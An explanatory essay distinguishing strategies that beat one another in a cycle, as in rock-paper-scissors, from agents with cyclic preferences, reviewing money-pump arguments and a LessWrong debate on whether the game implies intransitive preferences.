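# Intransitive dominance among strategies and intransitive preferences of agents

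## Beating and preferring, two relations that can form cycles

In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Strategies in a loop like this form a dominance cycle, also called intransitive dominance. In decision theory, the study of how a rational agent would choose, an agent has cyclic preferences if it strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A at the same time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists in particular have tended to treat the absence of such loops as a requirement of rationality. The most famous argument for this requirement is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to its starting position with less money. The two loops have the same shape and share much of their vocabulary, so it is easy to apply a conclusion about one to the other.

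### Relations, transitivity and cycles

A binary relation holds, or fails to hold, between two things taken in a given order. It is transitive if, whenever it holds from A to B and from B to C, it also holds from A to C. "Taller than" is transitive, so if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carla, Ann is taller than Carla. A relation that fails this condition even once is intransitive. "Beat", said of football teams over a season, can be intransitive, because the Reds can beat the Blues, the Blues can beat the Greens, and the Greens can still beat the Reds.

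A relation can fail to be transitive without forming a cycle. Foxes eat rabbits and rabbits eat clover, but foxes do not eat clover. This is not a cycle, because clover does not eat foxes. A cycle is a more drastic failure, because the chain returns to its starting point. Suppose a relation holds from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. If it were transitive, it would hold from A to C, and therefore from A to A. But nobody is taller than herself, no team beats itself and no agent strictly prefers an option to itself. A relation like these, which nothing can have to itself, is therefore always intransitive if it contains a cycle.

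A relation that contains a cycle cannot be represented by giving each item a single score. "Taller than" can be, because comparing two people's heights always shows who is taller. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, calls such a number an absolute ranking. Any transitive relation that compares every pair in a finite set has one. A dominance cycle has none, since rock's score would have to be higher than scissors', scissors' higher than paper's, and paper's higher than rock's.

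### Reading the cycle off the matrix

A strategy is a complete way of playing a game. In rock-paper-scissors, both players move once, at the same time, so "always rock" is a strategy. Another is to play each move with probability 1/3. This is a mixed strategy, meaning that the player picks a move at random with set probabilities. A payoff is the number a player receives for a given pair of strategies. In the lecture notes *Game Theory Basics I*, Nachbar (2023) gives a win the payoff 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The table shows the payoffs of the player who chooses the row. The other player receives the same number with its sign reversed, so the two payoffs always add up to zero and the game is called zero-sum.

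| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The three cells that contain a 1 show the cycle. They are in the rock row and scissors column, the scissors row and paper column, and the paper row and rock column.

Strategy X beats strategy Y if X gets the better result, on average or more often than not, when two players use them against each other. These two criteria agree in rock-paper-scissors, because with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1 the average is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. One of Nachbar's examples is a mixed strategy that plays rock one time in six, paper one time in three and scissors half the time. "Always rock" wins half its games against this mixture and loses a third, for an average of 1/6, so it beats the mixture. "Always paper" wins a sixth and loses half, for an average of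 −1/3, so it loses to the mixture. The even mixture, which plays each move one time in three, averages 0 against every strategy, so it neither beats nor loses to any of them.

Cyclic dominance does not require minds. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014) reviews such cycles in nature, including those among the mating strategies of side-blotched lizards and among competing strains of bacteria. In the basic model it describes, an individual of species A that meets one of species B either removes it, leaving an empty space, or replaces it with another A. Species B does the same to C, and C does the same to A. The model includes rates for these encounters, for reproduction into empty space and for mutation, but nothing that represents an individual's preferences.

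### Preference, with everything else fixed

Preference requires an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y", where the agent may be an individual or a group. An agent who strictly prefers X to Y does not strictly prefer Y to X. An agent who ranks the two equally is indifferent between them.

A preference here is one agent's ranking of two options it could have, with its beliefs and circumstances held fixed. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a book chapter on how economists model choice, gives the example of someone who prefers coffee to beer at seven in the morning with cereal, and beer to coffee on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. The person's choices reverse, but at no moment does the person hold two conflicting preferences. Beliefs must also be held fixed because what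 people prefer to do depends on what they expect to come of it. Investors may come to like a company's shares less when it settles a lawsuit, though they like money as much as before. So choosing A over B, B over C and C over A is evidence of cyclic preferences only if nothing that matters to the agent changed between the choices.

This remedy can be overdone. Suppose Jack prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. A defender of Jack could remove the cycle by splitting x into two options, "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z". The same move would remove any cycle, so if it were always allowed, transitivity would forbid nothing. The chapter cites a reply by the philosopher John Broome, who holds that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome's test looks right, but applying it requires first judging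 which differences are worth caring about.

For an example of a cycle that survives, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns to a case that Schumm published in 1987. A woman chooses between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a more attractive red ball than box 2, and she finds their other balls equally attractive. Box 2 has the better green ball in a comparison with box 3, and box 3 has the better blue ball in a comparison with box 1, again with nothing else to choose between them. She therefore prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3 and box 3 to box 1. (Her indifference has to be intransitive for this to work. She finds the red ball in box 3 as attractive as each of the other two red balls, yet she ranks those two apart. Differences too small to notice could produce that pattern.)

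### How the two relations differ

A strategy beats an opposing strategy that is in play at the same time, as when one player uses rock and another uses scissors. Preference instead relates alternatives, so a woman choosing between two boxes takes home the one she prefers and leaves the other in the shop.

The statements are also true for different reasons. "Rock beats scissors" follows from the rules of the game and can be checked by reading them. It would stay true even if both players hated winning. "She prefers box 1 to box 2" depends on how she evaluates the boxes, so inspecting the ornaments can't establish it without some evidence about her.

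A claim of preference must specify the agent, whereas "rock beats scissors" is complete without one. If Ann prefers A to B, Bob prefers B to C and Carla prefers C to A, their preferences form a loop when combined, but none of the three people has cyclic preferences. For an agent to have cyclic preferences, that agent must hold all three at the same time.

Some authors use one word for both relations. Klimenko defines "preference" as a relation in which one element has some advantage over another, and adds that in a competition the preferred element is the winner. This is reasonable for his purpose of building a common framework for law, biology and economics, because the algebra of cycles is the same whatever the relation means. But a sentence such as "intransitivity is common" can then be true of contests and give readers very little information about anybody's preferences.

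### Several meanings of "dominates"

The word "dominates" can also cause confusion because it is used in different senses, both of which allow cycles. In the biological literature on cyclic dominance, it means that one species displaces another. Richardson (1946), in *On Weakly Ordered Systems*, uses it for any relation that never holds from a thing to itself and never holds in both directions, and states that he does not assume transitivity.

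The standard notion in game theory, strict dominance, does not. As Nachbar defines it, X strictly dominates Y if X gives its player a higher expected payoff than Y whatever the other players do. The lecture notes *Strict Dominance* put the same condition in symbols. With u(X, s) for the payoff to a player who uses X against the opposing strategy s, it amounts to this:

u(X, s) > u(Y, s) for every s.

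The Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual illustration of strict dominance. In Nachbar's version, a player who defects gets 6 instead of 4 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting gives the player more in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating.

Strict dominance is transitive, and the proof takes two lines:

1. If X strictly dominates Y and Y strictly dominates Z, then u(X, s) > u(Y, s) and u(Y, s) > u(Z, s) for every s.
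2. Hence u(X, s) > u(Z, s) for every s, so X strictly dominates Z.

A cycle is impossible, because it would make u(X, s) greater than itself. Allowing ties does not change the result. *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies* uses a looser relation, in which the dominating strategy need only do at least as well in every case, and calls its transitivity obvious.

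The same proof fails for "beats". Whether rock beats scissors depends on one cell of the matrix, the payoff to rock against scissors, while strict dominance depends on both moves' whole rows. Rock does better than scissors against rock (0 to −1) and against scissors (1 to 0), but worse against paper (−1 to 1), so it does not strictly dominate scissors. No move in the game strictly dominates another. The proof worked for strict dominance because the opponent's move s stayed the same throughout the chain. With "beats", the opponent's move changes at each link, from scissors to paper to rock. The three comparisons therefore use different cells, which can all be positive without contradiction.

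In a symmetric zero-sum game like this one, a strategy that strictly dominates another also beats it. Any strategy Y scores 0 against itself, so if X strictly dominates Y, X must score more than 0 against Y. The converse is false, since in rock-paper-scissors each strategy beats another without strictly dominating it.

### Payoffs already rank the outcomes

The numbers in the matrix come from the players' preferences, and Nachbar derives them in two stages. The rules first assign an outcome to each pair of moves, either a win for one player or a tie. Each player then ranks the outcomes, and a utility function gives higher numbers to the outcomes that player ranks higher. The payoff for a pair of moves is the utility of its outcome. A father who wants his daughter to win would rank losing above winning, so his payoff for playing paper against rock would be −1, even though paper would still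 beat rock.

Utility in this sense only marks an option's place in a ranking. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* compares it to a list on lined paper. An agent called Jill writes the options she likes better on higher lines and options she ranks equally on the same line. She then numbers the lines in any way that increases towards the top. Nachbar notes that if only the ranking of win, tie and loss matters, −9, −10 and −100 would work as well as 1, 0 and −1.

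When outcomes depend on chance, the numbers must also represent how the player ranks gambles. Expected-utility theory assumes that numbers can be assigned so that the player always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Under this assumption, the two sets of numbers describe players with different preferences. An even chance of winning or losing averages 0 on the first scale, exactly as good as a tie. On the second it averages −54.5, far worse than the −10 of a tie, because a player with those utilities strongly wants to avoid losing.

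Jill's list also shows why assigning such numbers requires transitive preferences. If her preferences were cyclic, she would have to write A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible in a single list. An agent is coherent if its preferences satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory. These include transitivity and completeness, the requirement that the agent can compare any two options. Economists do not assume that real people always satisfy these axioms, and experiments have found systematic violations. But anyone who reads the entries in the rock-paper-scissors matrix as utilities assumes that each player ranks winning, tying and losing without a cycle, although the strategies in that matrix do form a dominance cycle.

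Does a cycle of either kind give any reason to expect a cycle of the other? For example, the loop among rock, paper and scissors might or might not be evidence of a loop in the preferences of an agent who plays them. The answer bears on the argument that adversaries will exploit incoherent AI systems until only coherent ones remain.

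## What a money-pump argument assumes about its target

The money pump is the standard account of what is wrong with cyclic preferences, so its assumptions determine which agents that criticism applies to. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells it as a story about a new professor and a corrupt dean. The professor prefers contract A, a full professorship at $5,000, to contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, because A brings more prestige for only slightly less money. She prefers B to contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, for the same reason. But she prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in prestige.

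In Gustafsson's example, the dean takes a $20 bribe for each change of contract, but $1 is enough to show how the pump works. Suppose the professor starts with contract A and $10.

| | Contract | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | A | $10 |
| After she pays $1 to swap A for C | C | $9 |
| After she pays $1 to swap C for B | B | $8 |
| After she pays $1 to swap B for A | A | $7 |

She made each swap because she preferred the new contract, even at that price, to the one in her hand. She is now down $3 with the contract she had at the start, and the dean can begin again. With X ≻ Y for "she strictly prefers X to Y", her preferences are:

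A − $3 ≻ B − $2 ≻ C − $1 ≻ A ≻ A − $3

The first three links make her accept the swaps. The last one makes the result a loss by her own standards.

### What the pump needs

A money-pump argument assumes that one agent makes all the trades. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), describes a married couple who own things jointly and can each trade them without asking the other. Suppose the wife prefers C to A and A to B, while the husband prefers B to C. The wife pays to swap A for C, the husband pays to swap C for B, and the wife pays to swap B for A. The couple has A again but is $3 poorer. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences, so the loss shows only a lack of coordination between them.

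The preferences must also be strict, and the agent must hold them all at the same time. An agent indifferent between A, B and C has no reason to pay to swap them. Preferences that change over time can produce trades that only look like a money pump. In the discussion of the forum post *a confusion about preference orderings*, one commenter imagines preferring a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and paying $1 to swap every Saturday and every Monday. This is not a pump, because each dollar buys the shirt the commenter prefers for that day. The commenter builds a real pump by fixing the day. Someone has a ticket for a red shirt next Monday and, for that Monday, prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. This person swaps the red ticket for a yellow one and the yellow for a green one, then pays $1 to get the red ticket back, ending up with the original ticket and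 one dollar less.

A money-pump argument assumes that an option is worth the same to the agent whatever the agent turned down to get it. Gustafsson discusses an example of Broome's in which someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. Three swaps, costing $3 in total, could take this person from home to the mountains, then to Rome, then home again. But staying at home by refusing the first swap would have been cowardly, while staying at home after the last swap means turning down only Rome, so the person has paid $3 for a different option from the one they started with.

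Any victim of a pump could try the same defence by describing the final A as "A when I could have kept A for free" and claiming to dislike it. Gustafsson blocks this with a test much like Broome's, under which cowardice counts as a difference that a rational person may care about but the mere availability of another option does not. If the person also prefers mountaineering to staying home without cowardice, the preferences are cyclic after all and the pump works.

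An option's value can also depend on the opponent. A tennis player might pay $1 to exchange her heavy racket for a light one before one match, and $1 to change back before the next, because the two opponents play differently. She ends up with her original racket and $2 less, but she had the racket she wanted in both matches.

The agent must be willing to pay for what it prefers. If the professor only just prefers C at a price of 50 cents to A, the professor will refuse to pay $1 and the series will end at the first offer, though a price of 10 cents would keep it going. Gustafsson assumes that an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers some slightly worse version of X to Y. This excludes an agent that refuses on principle to pay for anything. If even the smallest coin is too much, the exploiter can ask for a small chance of receiving the coin. The payment can be in anything the agent cares about,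 but an agent that doesn't care about money loses nothing by its own standards by paying it. The exploiter needs only one payment, at the last swap.

That last swap must restore the first position exactly. If the professor stopped after one swap, she would have paid $1 for a contract she prefers to A, which is an ordinary purchase. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) use this condition in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* to reject a scheme by John Cantwell. Whatever the agent does first in Cantwell's scheme, it ends up paying for something it could have had for free. But an agent that started with A may end up with B or C, so it may be better off than before, and it is unclear whether anyone has profited at its expense.

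Timing also matters if the options include lotteries. The forum post *Money pumping* defines a strong money pump as one that returns both sides to the same assets and lotteries before any lottery pays out, so the exploiter can start again immediately. In a weak money pump, lotteries may pay out along the way, and the agent ends up where it would have been without trading, minus the payment. The exploiter then has to wait for another opportunity.

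### An agent that sees the series coming

So far the professor has treated each offer as if it were the last. The most common objection to the money pump is that a sensible agent would look ahead. Frederic Schick argued in 1986 that someone who sees the later offers coming can refuse to go on. As Rabinowicz points out, losing to someone who knows more is no sign of irrationality, so a fair test has to let the agent know the whole series in advance. A defender of the pump therefore can't answer Schick by having the exploiter keep the plan secret.

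An agent with this knowledge can use backward induction, working out what it would do at the last choice and reasoning back to the first. At the third offer, the professor would swap B for A, since she prefers A − $3 to B − $2. The second offer is therefore a choice between keeping C at a total cost of $1 and ending up with A at a total cost of $3. She would presumably refuse, since she prefers C to A and C is also cheaper here. The first offer is then a choice between A and C − $1, and she accepts, paying $1 for C and keeping it. (If she did prefer A − $3 to C − $1, she would foresee making all three swaps and refuse the first.) Either way, the dean has not pumped her, although her preferences are still cyclic.

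Rabinowicz once defended this objection himself, but in 1997 he found that it fails against a persistent exploiter, who makes exactly three offers and repeats any offer that the agent refuses. The agent will accept the last offer whatever has happened before, because no more will follow. Refusing an earlier offer therefore only leaves the agent one step further back in the loop when the series ends. Since this agent always prefers to be one step further on, even at the price charged, it accepts all three offers and finishes with A − $3.

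This pump depends on a controversial feature of backward induction. The agent has to predict how it would choose after irrationally refusing an offer, and to assume that it would be rational from then on. But an agent that has just made one mistake might reasonably expect to make another. Rabinowicz thought that a series of three offers was too short for this to matter much. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), notes that a single mistake could be enough to shake an agent's confidence in its own rationality if that confidence was already weak.

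Dougherty's own pump requires no such predictions. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. However much ice cream she has, she prefers a pint of strawberry to a pint of vanilla and some money, a pint of chocolate to one of strawberry, and a pint of vanilla to one of chocolate. Mr Whippee offers her three swaps:

1. a pint of vanilla and a small payment for a pint of strawberry;
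2. a pint of strawberry for a pint of chocolate;
3. a pint of chocolate for a pint of vanilla.

Jones starts with all three flavours, so she can accept or refuse each swap whatever she does about the others. This gives eight possible outcomes, which Dougherty compares in pairs that differ in only one decision. Suppose Jones accepts the second and third swaps. If she also accepts the first, she ends up with one pint of each flavour and less money. If she refuses it, she has two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and all her money. The only difference is that accepting gives her a pint of strawberry instead of a pint of vanilla, for a payment, and she prefers the strawberry even at that price. The same reasoning applies to the other three pairs for the first swap and to all the pairs for the second and third. Accepting each swap is therefore better for her, whatever she expects to do later,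 so she makes all three and pays to end up with the pints she started with.

Dougherty acknowledges that the argument has limits. It doesn't work against Smith, who shares Jones's cyclic preferences over single pints but has transitive preferences once he has two or more. Nor does it work against cycles among things that don't come in units. It also assumes that Jones's choices don't cause one another. If accepting the first swap made her accept the rest and refusing it made her refuse the rest, she should compare making all three swaps with making none, and refuse. Dougherty argues that the choices are independent if her preferences stay fixed and she chooses only on the basis of them. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree, arguing that a choice made now could still damage her rationality later.

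### Paying before the loop begins

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz propose the Upfront Money Pump, which avoids both problems. The agent starts with A and knows that up to three offers are coming. Accepting any of them ends the series.

- The first offer is to pay $1 and keep A.
- If the agent refuses, it can swap A for B.
- If it refuses again, it can swap A for C.

An agent that refuses all three offers keeps A for free. The agent has the same cyclic preferences as before and also prefers A − $1 to B. The table shows the reasoning through the decision tree, from the last offer to the first.

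| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | C | A | C |
| Second | B | C, by accepting the third offer | B |
| First | A − $1 | B, by accepting the second offer | A − $1 |

The agent pays $1 at the first offer because it foresees that its own preferences would otherwise lead it to B. It never trades around the full cycle, and it could have kept both A and the dollar by refusing three times.

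This pump is less open to the objection about past mistakes, because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. The argument requires only that the agent stay rational, and trust itself to, as long as it has made no mistake. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. The agent would then still be rational at the second offer. If refusing that offer were rational too, the agent would expect to choose rationally at the third and take C. But it prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer can't be rational, and the agent would take B. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to B, which the agent likes less than A − $1, and this contradicts the supposition that refusing was rational.

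The loss can also be large. If the agent would keep each preference in the cycle even at an extra cost of one cent, a longer series of similar offers makes the agent pay more than $1 million at the first one.

The forum post *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the agent could decide to refuse every offer and stick to that decision. It disputes Gustafsson's assumption that only the options an agent can still reach should affect its choice. To stick to the plan, the agent would have to refuse C at the third offer while still preferring it to A, and Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against one's own preference in this way. If the plan instead changes the agent's preferences so that it now prefers A to C, the agent has escaped by giving up its cyclic preferences, which Gustafsson counts as a success for the argument. He also considers a preference for keeping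 to plans for their own sake, and replies that having made a plan is no reason to follow it.

Arif Ahmed suggested a different defence in 2017, in which the agent avoids, where it can, any move that might lead to an outcome it would not pick from the full set. This agent would refuse the first offer above. Gustafsson answers with a more complicated pump, involving chance events, in which every first move leads to such an outcome, so Ahmed's rule gives no protection.

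These replies work better as arguments about rationality than as predictions of whether an agent will lose money. An agent that can stick to its plan keeps A and pays nothing, whether or not sticking to the plan is rational. Rabinowicz sees this self-control as a useful ability that people have to different degrees, but he denies that rationality requires it.

### Exploitable and irrational

Rabinowicz separates two claims that money-pump arguments often conflate. The first is that an exploiter can pump an agent with cyclic preferences, and the second is that this vulnerability shows the preferences to be irrational. He designed his own pump to establish the first, but he doubts the second because whether an attitude is rational also depends on the grounds for it. He compares the cyclic agent to a woman who expects to be brainwashed into being too sceptical about some hypothesis. She is right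 not to trust her future beliefs, yet a bookmaker who offers her suitable bets before and after the brainwashing can guarantee that she loses, even though her present beliefs are not at fault. Rabinowicz concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since the cyclic agent doesn't expect its judgement to get worse, and his later paper with Gustafsson leaves the question open.

Gustafsson defends the second claim with two principles. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. The second is that if a combination of preferences would force an agent to break a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation, that combination is irrational in every situation. It therefore doesn't matter whether anyone ever meets a dean like the one in the story. Gustafsson says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects.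 Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, reads the original example similarly, holding that the bribes make the inconsistency obvious but that the candidate's choices would be irrational even if he never let the department head pump him.

Money-pump arguments give more weight to a payment than to a missed sure gain, even though either can leave the agent equally worse off. In the problem that Rabinowicz devised for *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, a cyclic agent that looks ahead misses a sure gain. But Gustafsson argues that a test based on missed gains would count too many agents as irrational. Suppose someone offers an agent more and more money in an endless series of steps, but an agent who never stops must return everything and pay a little extra. Wherever the agent stops, one more step would have brought it more. Any agent that simply likes money therefore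 misses a sure gain, but it can still avoid paying for what it could have kept for free.

The most useful way to check whether a series of real-life losses is a money pump is to see whether the last trade returns the agent to the same position, with only the payment gone. It does in the case of the Monday ticket, but not when someone pays to get the green shirt back on Saturday, because that person never wanted the green shirt for the weekdays in between. Bets on races need particular care because nobody can hand back a bet that has paid out. Repeated games do too, because people sometimes call a player who keeps losing a money pump.

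## Why a rock-paper-scissors player need not have cyclic preferences

A rock-paper-scissors player chooses without knowing the opponent's move, so which move she prefers depends on what she expects the opponent to do. For any given expectation, she can work out how well each of her moves does on average, and a ranking by averages can't contain a loop.

### From a belief to a ranking

Suppose she thinks that the opponent will play rock with probability r, paper with probability p and scissors with probability s. A win is worth 1 to her, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Rock wins against scissors and loses to paper, so its expected payoff is the chance of scissors minus the chance of paper. The other moves work the same way:

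- rock: s − p
- paper: r − s
- scissors: p − r

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player always prefers the move with the higher expected payoff. She cannot prefer paper to rock, rock to scissors and scissors to paper, because paper's expected payoff would then have to be higher than itself.

Paper's expected payoff minus rock's is (r − s) − (s − p), which equals 1 − 3s because the three probabilities add up to 1. She therefore prefers paper to rock exactly when she gives scissors a probability below one third. Similarly, she prefers rock to scissors when she gives paper less than one third, and scissors to paper when she gives rock less than one third. She cannot have all three preferences at once, because three probabilities below one third add up to less than 1. The reverse cycle is also impossible, since it would require three probabilities above one third.

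Against an opponent who plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, paper wins 40% of games and loses 30%, for an average score of +0.1. Rock wins 30% and loses 30%, for an average of 0. Scissors wins 30% and loses 40%, for an average of −0.1. The player therefore prefers paper to rock, rock to scissors and, as transitivity requires, paper to scissors.

An exploiter can make little money from her. Suppose she plays for $1 a hand and values small sums at face value, and the exploiter offers to sell her a change of move before she shows her hand. If she is holding rock, she will pay up to 10 cents to change to paper. She will then pay nothing to change to scissors, because scissors is worth 20 cents less to her than paper. The exploiter has made one ordinary sale and cannot bring her back to rock at a profit.

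If the opponent plays all three moves equally often, every move has an average payoff of 0, so the player is indifferent among them and won't pay to switch. *Evolutionary stability in quantum games* (2007) recommends choosing each move with probability 1/3 when a player can't predict the opponent. Against an opponent who plays evenly, this does no better than always playing rock, but it prevents the opponent from predicting the player's next move.

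The result holds in any game, whatever the payoffs, as long as the player has a definite belief. If q(s) is the probability she gives to the opposing strategy s, the expected payoff of her strategy X is

U(X) = the sum of q(s) × u(X, s) over every s.

For a given belief about the opponent's play, U(X) assigns each move X a single score, so the moves can be ranked without a cycle. No such scores can represent the "beats" relation when it contains a cycle. Mixed strategies fit into the same ranking as the moves. A mixture's expected payoff is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of its moves, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

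Her belief about the opponent's move may even depend on her own choice. Suppose the opponent can read her face and always plays the winning reply. She should then expect scissors if she chooses paper, and paper if she chooses rock. Each move still has a single expected payoff, −1, so all three tie again.

Given a player's belief about the opponent, each move is a gamble over winning, tying and losing. The standard justification for ranking gambles by expected utility is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) states a version in which any agent whose preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms ranks them by expected utility under some utility function. One of the axioms is transitivity, so using the theorem to prove that nobody has cyclic preferences would be circular. A player can violate the axioms and have cyclic preferences among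 the moves. But the derivation shows that someone can understand the game perfectly, want only to win, and have no cyclic preferences.

The same conclusion holds for any rule that gives each move its own score, not just expected payoff. A pessimist who scores each move by its worst result gives all three −1 and is indifferent among them. Preferences can form a cycle only under a rule that compares moves in pairs without first scoring each one.

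### Changing moves as beliefs change

People often reason about the game in circles: "She'll play rock, so I should play paper. But she'll expect that and play scissors, so I should play rock. But then she'll play paper, so I should play scissors." Each choice in this chain depends on a different assumption about what the opponent will play. The table shows how the player's ranking of the three moves changes with the player's belief about the opponent.

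| Chance of rock, paper, scissors | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 | paper, rock, scissors |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | scissors, paper, rock |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | rock, scissors, paper |

No single row contains all three comparisons that form the loop: paper over rock, scissors over paper, and rock over scissors. The loop can be built by taking one comparison from each row, but each row reflects a different belief about the opponent. When the player expects a lot of rock, she prefers paper to rock and ranks scissors last, and she stops ranking scissors last only when she changes her mind about the opponent.

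A player might also cycle through the moves over many games. Suppose two players each count the other's past moves and play the best response to those frequencies, a learning rule that game theorists call fictitious play. Both open with rock, and both change moves whenever the current one ties with another for best. Each then plays paper twice, scissors three times and rock again. These changes need not mean that they prefer paper to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors, because each change responded to a different record of past moves. When they gave up paper, each had seen one rock and two papers, and when they gave up scissors, each had also seen three scissors. If someone charged them for each change, they would be like the tennis player who pays to change rackets between opponents.

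*On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) defines an agent's expected-utility preferences separately at each information set, which represents what the agent knows when it chooses. The definition fixes the agent's beliefs and tastes at that information set. An agent that learns something new is at a different information set and may rank its options differently, even if its tastes have not changed.

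In a game with a dominance cycle, how a player ranks at least two of the moves must depend on what they believe the opponent will do. This follows from Klimenko's work on "conditional ranking", which scores each item by its average result against a chosen reference group. When the group is the opponent's mixed strategy, the score is the expected payoff. Klimenko proves that if the items ranked in the same order against every reference group, the underlying relation would have to be transitive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, defecting ranks first whatever the player believes. Rock-paper-scissors players therefore need to think about the opponent, but the cycle doesn't make their preferences cyclic.

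### Neither cycle implies the other

An agent with or without cyclic preferences can play a game with or without a dominance cycle.

| | Agent without cyclic preferences | Agent with cyclic preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **Dominance cycle** | A rock-paper-scissors player who expects 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, and ranks paper first, rock second and scissors last | A player of the same game, with the same expectation, who would pay a cent to change rock for paper, paper for scissors or scissors for rock |
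| **No dominance cycle** | A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who prefers defecting to cooperating | The woman who prefers box 1 of Christmas ornaments to box 2, box 2 to box 3 and box 3 to box 1 |

The player at the top left shows that a dominance cycle does not imply cyclic preferences. The converse also fails, because the woman with the ornaments has cyclic preferences but no opponent, and nothing in her situation beats anything else.

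The player at the top right has cyclic preferences and is playing a cyclic game, but the game doesn't explain her preferences. If she starts with rock, an exploiter can sell paper to her, then scissors, then rock, leaving her with her original move and three cents poorer. This works because she would pay to switch from paper to scissors, even though her own beliefs imply that scissors does worse. Perhaps she always prefers whichever of two moves beats the other, without considering what her opponent is likely to play. If the player from the top left were in her place, with the same belief and the same opponent, the exploiter would make only one sale.

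### An exchange on LessWrong

Commenters on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, argued over this point under jimrandomh's (2011) *Value Stability and Aggregation*, a post about how to combine separate pieces of a value system into a whole. One commenter, endoself, challenged anyone who rejected expected utility to name the axiom they disagreed with. Another, jacob_cannell, replied that a single number was too crude to represent human values. When endoself asked for three things over which preference isn't transitive, jacob_cannell offered paper, rock and scissors.

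A third commenter, Sniffnoy, objected that although paper beats rock when the two meet, this is no reason to prefer paper to rock. Sniffnoy added that a player would prefer paper if the opponent were especially likely to play scissors. The objection is right, but the example names the wrong move, since rock is the better choice against an opponent who is likely to play scissors.

Endoself then considered an opponent who plays 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, and ranked the moves from best to worst as paper, rock, scissors. If the opponent played all three equally often, endoself wrote, there would be "no preferences, not circular preferences". A player in either case would not keep switching from rock to paper to scissors forever in search of a better move. Paper beats rock, but it is not necessarily a better choice than rock, and endoself wrote that "equating these two concepts is a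 level confusion".

"Paper beats rock" describes the result once both players have moved, but a player has to form a preference between paper and rock before then.

Jacob_cannell had a better argument in reserve. If both players can choose only between paper and rock, paper is always the right choice. If they can choose only between rock and scissors, rock is, and if only between scissors and paper, scissors is. These are real preferences, and they seem to form a loop. They are even independent of belief, because in each two-move game one move strictly dominates the other. Sniffnoy replied that these are three different games, and that preferring paper in one of them isn't the same as preferring paper in rock-paper-scissors. This is correct. Paper is the better move when the opponent can't play scissors, and nothing follows about its value when the opponent can. (Some pairwise bets on dice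 also form a loop of sensible choices, and there too the opposing option changes from one bet to the next.)

Another participant, whose name no longer appears, told a story about two tribes who bring sacrifices to a raven god. In one mood the god prefers ravens to obsidian, in another it prefers obsidian to flesh, and in a third it prefers flesh to ravens. Endoself answered that the god's preferences depend on its state, so it prefers a raven to obsidian only while in the first mood. A commenter called wnoise pointed out that the tribes are the ones making the choices. A tribe that doesn't know the god's mood can estimate how likely each mood is and rank the three gifts, just as a player ranks the three moves.

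The most serious counterexample in the thread did not involve a game. Jacob_cannell imagined someone who ranks fishing above dancing and dancing above reading when all three are available, but who would choose reading over fishing if those were the only two. This could be a real case of cyclic preferences, because one person is choosing without an opponent and only the available activities need change. Endoself asked whether anyone would call it rational and said that he or she would try to correct such a pattern. That reply addresses whether cyclic preferences are defensible, whereas the reply to the rock-paper-scissors example was that it contained no cyclic preferences.

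### How the two notions merge in print

Authors can describe the game without mentioning preferences. *Non-Transitive Quantum Games*, for example, says in a caption that the "winning strategies are non-transitive". But the same chain of symbols, R > S > P > R, could represent someone's preferences. A contributor to the discussion of *a confusion about preference orderings* notes that without some account of what the items are and when the agent would choose between them, such a chain is only a set with a relation on it, and an argument about whether the relation ought to be transitive has no philosophical content.

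Klimenko uses one symbol for both "is preferred to" and "wins against". He therefore describes rock-paper-scissors as a game whose rules "specify intransitive preferences", which is true under his broad definition of preference. The difficulty comes when he turns from the rules to a player who must choose between two moves while the opponent has to take the third. He concludes that this player would prefer paper to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors.

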